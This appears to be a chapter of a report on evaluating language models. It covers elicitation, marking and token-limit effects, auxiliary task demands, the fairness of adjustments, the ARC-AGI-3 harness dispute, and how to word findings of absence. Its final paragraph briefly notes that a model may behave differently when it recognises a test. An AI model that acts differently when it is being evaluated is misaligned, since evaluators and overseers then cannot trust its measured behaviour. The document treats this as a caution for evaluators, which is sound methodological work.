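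A common warning sign of a faulty item is that models that do well on the rest of the test do badly on it. Jiang and colleagues recommend checking for such items, but evaluators should read them to tell whether they are faulty before deleting any. If a shortcut solves most of a benchmark's items, the models that use it best will get high scores overall and fail the few items where it doesn't work. Those items would look faulty even though they were the only ones that tested the intended ability.

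Jiang and colleagues have started OpenEval, a public collection of item-level results. Publishing the questions as well would make leaks more likely, but evaluators can keep the text secret and still release each model's result on each item with basic facts about the item, such as its format, which passage it belongs to and how long each option is. An outsider could produce the table above from that information.

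## Interpreting low scores and untested abilities

Item-level results show which questions a model failed, but not why. The model may lack the ability, or it may have run out of space before answering, refused, misread the instructions, or given a right answer in a form the marking program did not recognise. Evaluators use the word *elicitation* for choosing the prompt, tools, time and format that bring out a model's best performance.

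### Where to look first

It makes sense to start with the checks that need only the saved responses, because they cost little and often settle the matter.

| Order | Possible cause | How it shows in the results | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marking | Right answers among those marked wrong | Mark a sample by hand |
| 2 | Length limit | Responses that stop at the limit with no final answer | Raise the limit and rerun |
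| 3 | Refusal | Responses that decline the task | Count them separately from wrong answers |
| 4 | Answer format | Sound working followed by an invalid answer, or one letter chosen almost every time | Accept answers in another form |
| 5 | Prompt | Sensible answers to a different question | Reword the task or add worked examples |
| 6 | Tools and memory | Good plans with slips in carrying them out, or repeated rediscovery of the same facts | Allow a calculator, code or saved notes |
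| 7 | Missing ability | Complete, valid answers that stay wrong after the other checks | Try easier and more varied items |

Suppose a second invented model takes the reading benchmark, writes out its reasoning before each answer, and scores 41%. An evaluator reads the 590 responses that earned no credit. In 70 of them, the model gave the text of the right option instead of its letter. Another 250 stopped at the length limit, 40 were refusals, and 230 chose a wrong option.

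Correcting the marking raises the score to 48%. The model was right on 480 of the 710 items it answered, or 68%, but it might not do as well on the other 290, since the items that used up the limit were probably harder. Its true score is between 48%, if it would have failed all the unanswered items, and 77%, if it would have got them all right. The evaluator has to rerun those items to narrow the range.

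### How much marking and length limits matter

In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) measured both effects with Qwen3-8B, a small downloadable model, on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K. To isolate the effect of marking, Verma ran three answer-finding programs on the same saved responses. Taking the last number in each response as the answer gave a score of 90.37%. Looking for a number after the four hash signs that GSM8K places before a final answer gave 87.87%. A looser search for certain phrases and equals signs gave 54.59%.

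In another experiment, Verma changed only the maximum number of tokens in a response.

| Token limit | Accuracy | Responses cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

With the model's separate reasoning mode on, accuracy at the 256-token limit was 8.4%, because the reasoning used up all the tokens. Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that evaluators often copy a limit from tests of models that don't reason first, and advises them to count how many responses were cut off before trusting any score.

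Harder problems take more tokens to solve, so a tight token limit can lower a model's score. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that a Qwen model with about 4 billion parameters averaged 62.4% with a limit of about 8,000 tokens and 31.9% with a limit of 2,048. Versions of the same model trained to reason more briefly scored 61.0% and 62.3% with responses of about 2,000 tokens. The original model therefore scored low under the tight limit because of its habit of writing at length, which short training could change.

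A shared token limit can also distort comparisons between models. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 78.9% using about 380 tokens per answer, and Phi-4-reasoning scored 72.2% using about 6,070. A limit of 1,024 tokens lowered Phi-4-reasoning's score to 53.5%. *Broken Chains* (2026) gave models from four companies a tenth of their usual token allowance on AIME problems. The OpenAI and DeepSeek models solved none, while Grok solved 83%. Gemini solved 17% with shortened reasoning and 67% with no reasoning.

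Excluding cut-off responses does not correct the score, because a model tends to finish easy problems first. At a 512-token limit on GSM8K, *The Coupling Tax* (2026) found 99.0% accuracy among finished responses and 31.8% among cut-off ones, so the 99.0% overstates the model's accuracy. However, excluding cut-off responses doesn't always affect the conclusion. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), GPT-5 ran out of tokens on 3% to 25% of binary additions, depending on how the researchers wrote the numbers. Excluding those responses would have raised accuracy at some problem sizes by up to 0.58 on a scale of 0 to 1, but would not have changed the overall grade for any task.

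The token limit does not always explain a low score. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) investigated a small model whose accuracy fell as its responses grew longer. Doubling the limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens did not change this pattern, and most of the responses that exceeded the first limit also exceeded the second. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) found that Olmo-3-7B ended its responses too early after further training on examples without reasoning. On GSM8K, 78.9% of its responses stopped in the middle of the reasoning, but none had reached the limit, so raising it would not have helped.

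Even the program that runs the model can affect its score. Verma cites a 2026 study by Pape and colleagues in which GSM8K accuracy varied by 16.6 points across five such programs, with the same model, prompts and hardware.

### Auxiliary demands

A model may give complete, valid answers and still fail because of how the evaluator asked the question. Developmental psychologists have argued about this problem in children for decades. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when they hear its name, long before they can say it, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand.

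Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, apply the idea of auxiliary demands to LLMs. An *auxiliary demand* is a challenge in a test that is unrelated to the ability being measured. Reducing such demands is different from making the tested skill itself easier to perform. Larger numbers make arithmetic harder, whereas turning the sums into word problems adds a demand for reading.

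They tested 13 models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, on four abilities, measuring each in two ways.

| Ability | Method with higher demands | Method with lower demands |
|---|---|---|
| Completing patterns of digits | Write the missing digits | Compare the probabilities of listed answers |
| Resisting a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the right and tempting answers |
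| Predicting the last word of a passage | Respond to a question about which word comes next | Read off the probability of the word |
| Recognising a grammatical sentence | Reply "1" or "2" when asked which sentence is better | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences |

For three of the abilities, they measured the gap between methods in log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is accuracy. If a small model scores 80% by one method and 50% by the other, the gap is ln 4 − ln 1, or 1.39. If a larger model scores 95% and 90%, the gap is ln 19 − ln 9, or 0.75. For word prediction, they compared log probabilities directly.

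Models generally did better with the lower-demand methods, and the gap between methods tended to be smaller for larger models. This relationship between gap and model size was statistically significant for every ability except resisting tempting answers. The lower-demand methods also detected abilities earlier in the training of one model, OLMo 7B.

Guessing could explain part of the first two comparisons. A model guessing at random will sometimes pick the right answer from a list but will almost never write it unaided, and guessing can raise weak models' scores the most. The grammar test is better evidence, because both methods offer two choices. These were small models without post-training, so the results don't show how large the gap is in a 2026 commercial model. Outsiders often can't read a commercial model's probabilities to measure it.

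### The charge of human-centred bias

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue that researchers apply the distinction between performance and competence unevenly. Researchers ask whether an LLM took a shortcut when it succeeds, but often conclude that it lacks the ability when it fails. Millière and Rathkopf call the second habit *auxiliary oversight*, and suspect that it comes from a reasonable wish not to treat machines as people.

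Three kinds of hidden obstacle can lower a model's score. The first is an auxiliary demand, which is something the task requires besides the ability being tested. The second is too little computation. An experimental model that refines its internal state before answering was told that someone making lamps from glow sticks and jars needed larger jars, and had to decide what was too big. After a few rounds of refinement it favoured "jars", but after more rounds it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". The third is interference between methods. A small network can learn a general way to do modular addition (arithmetic that wraps round, as on a clock) and still make mistakes because answers it memorised earlier interfere with it.

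Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) calls for "species-fair" comparisons, which put people and machines under equivalent constraints. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a study by Lakretz and colleagues, which found that people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, but the models had received none of these. When Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

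The human standard can also be too high. Buckner's *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses *anthropofabulation* to mean scoring machines against an inflated picture of human competence. On HANS, for instance, online workers averaged only 76%, so a model with the same score would hardly have shown a failing specific to machines. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, question whether evaluation should start with benchmarks written for people.

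Millière and Rathkopf's other charge, *mechanistic chauvinism*, concerns successes, and is the assumption that a method must lack generality because people don't use it. They would deny that a model can add if it looked up every sum in a giant table, but not if it used an unfamiliar method that worked on new sums. Claude's two-route addition, which combines an estimate with a memorised last digit, is a real example of an unfamiliar but sound method.

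The charge of auxiliary oversight is harder to assess, because people can disagree about what counts as auxiliary. Webb and colleagues found that LLMs matched or beat average human performance on letter puzzles of the form "if ABC becomes ABD, what does MNO become?" The models did worse when Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, and Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting through the new alphabet, which LLMs do badly without a tool such as Python. Millière and Rathkopf accept that people have to count too, but think counting hinders people less than it hinders LLMs.

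An evaluator could test that reply by giving the model a list of which letter follows which. If the model then solved the puzzles, counting was probably the obstacle, but if it still failed, that explanation would look weak. Without such a test, a defender could excuse any failure by proposing another obstacle. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as what a system can do under ideal conditions, so somebody has to specify in advance which conditions are ideal enough.

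### When an adjustment is fair

Making a test easier until the model passes can distort the result as badly as leaving an obstacle in place. Highlighting the relevant sentence in each passage would probably raise scores on the invented reading benchmark, but finding that sentence is part of reading. Hu and Frank acknowledge that even offering a list of answers, one of the lower-demand methods, can introduce cues.

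An adjustment is fair if it removes a difficulty that lies outside the claim being tested and reveals nothing about the answer. Fairness therefore depends on the claim. Giving the model a calculator is fair when testing whether it can set up a word problem, but not when testing its arithmetic. A 500-token limit is unfair when the claim is about what a model can work out, but fair if the buyer's product will impose the same limit.

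One way to check whether an adjustment raises a score without drawing on the tested ability is to try it on a version of the test where that ability can't help. If a new prompt raises the reading score by 12 points with the passages and by 11 points without them, most of the gain comes from the model making better use of the answer options.

Searching for the best prompt biases the reported score upward. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 equally good prompts on a model that is right half the time, each on a fresh sample of 200 items. The standard error of each score is 3.5 points, and the highest of the 20 scores will on average be about 1.9 standard errors above the true value. The "best" prompt would therefore appear between 6 and 7 points better by luck. Choosing the prompt on one set of items and reporting the score on another removes this bias. A comparison between models also requires similar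 effort in finding a prompt for each, or the ranking will partly reflect differences in effort.

### The same model at 70% and 100%

The largest recent dispute over fairness concerns ARC-AGI-3, a non-language test made up of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Its score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official *harness*, the software that connects the model to the test.

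That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score rose to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates the average human tester's score at 48%.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in that result, but ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, later reported an even larger effect in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The paper gives scores on ARC Prize's semi-private games with the standard harness and with an adapter that uses OpenAI's memory features.

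| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with the adapter. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5% in the equivalent setups. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard harness, 81.2%, so which model was best depended on the harness.

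The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far in attributing the 99.9% to the surrounding software. The adapter revealed no rules of the games and only preserved what the model had already worked out. Human players also remember their thoughts from one move to the next. The adapter is therefore a fair adjustment when the claim is that the model can learn an unfamiliar game.

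There is a good case for using the standard harness to rank models from different companies. The Decoder reported that ARC Prize defended it as the fairer basis for comparison. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. It treats a third setup, in which Astra could write and run code, as a test of the model and its tools together, because the human players had no such help.

Refusals can move a language score just as far, as they did for Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond.

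### Abilities nobody thought to test

Better elicitation can only correct the score on tasks already in the benchmark. The invented reading questions could never show whether a model can write a crossword or spot a forged letter. A benchmark with an answer key also can't include problems that nobody has solved. Evaluators have to look for abilities outside the benchmark in less structured ways.

**Open-ended exploration.** An evaluator can put a model in an unfamiliar setting and study what it does as well as whether it succeeds. ARC Prize found from replays of GPT-6 Astra's games that the model had invented a compact algebraic notation for tracking objects and planning moves. When it could run code, it also built its own tools. For a maze with guards, it wrote programs to find routes, deal with combat and moving patrols, and check its predictions against what happened. The score alone would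 not have shown any of this. The games still have fixed rules and goals, so they cover only a small part of what a model could encounter in the world.

Experts can also use a model in their own work, where they can recognise a valuable result that no answer key contains. Faisal reports that in 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Such a result shows what the expert and the model can do together, but not how much the expert contributed or how often the model would succeed, since failed attempts rarely become news. Expert use can also expose a misleading low score. OpenAI looked into its ARC-AGI-3 results partly because GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the puzzle games, which seemed hard to reconcile with its having already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks.

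Automated task generation can test a wider range of tasks than people can write by hand. One LLM proposes tasks, another attempts them, and a program or a person checks the results. Later tasks are chosen to differ from those already tried. The search is limited to tasks that the first model can generate and the checker can mark. Generated items need the same checks as any others, because the LLM that writes them may leave cues to the answers, as one did in the replica of MMLU. A model may then score highly by using those cues, without having the ability the task was meant to test.

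### How to word a finding of absence

No test can establish that a model can't analyse contracts. A defensible statement would be that in December 2026, this version of the model solved none of 100 contract problems with a 32,000-token limit, no tools, and whichever of five prompts had worked best on separate problems. Readers can then see which conditions to change.

A model that scores zero may still succeed occasionally. If its true success rate on such problems is *p*, the chance that it fails 100 independent ones is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 3%, so a score of zero out of 100 is compatible with a success rate of up to about 3%. Such a rate could matter a great deal if the task is dangerous and a user can try it thousands of times.

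The baseline for a four-option test is the 25% expected from guessing, not zero. A score of 27% on 400 questions has a 95% interval of roughly 23% to 31%. The model may know nothing, but it could also know 8% of the answers and guess the rest, which would give an expected score at the top of that interval (0.08 + 0.25 × 0.92 = 0.31). It is therefore accurate to say that the model did no better than guessing on this test, but not that it has no knowledge of the subject.

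A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so evaluators should not claim that a finding applies to ordinary use without evidence from that setting. If nobody tested an ability, they should enter "not tested" in the table of scores, because readers can easily mistake a blank for a zero.
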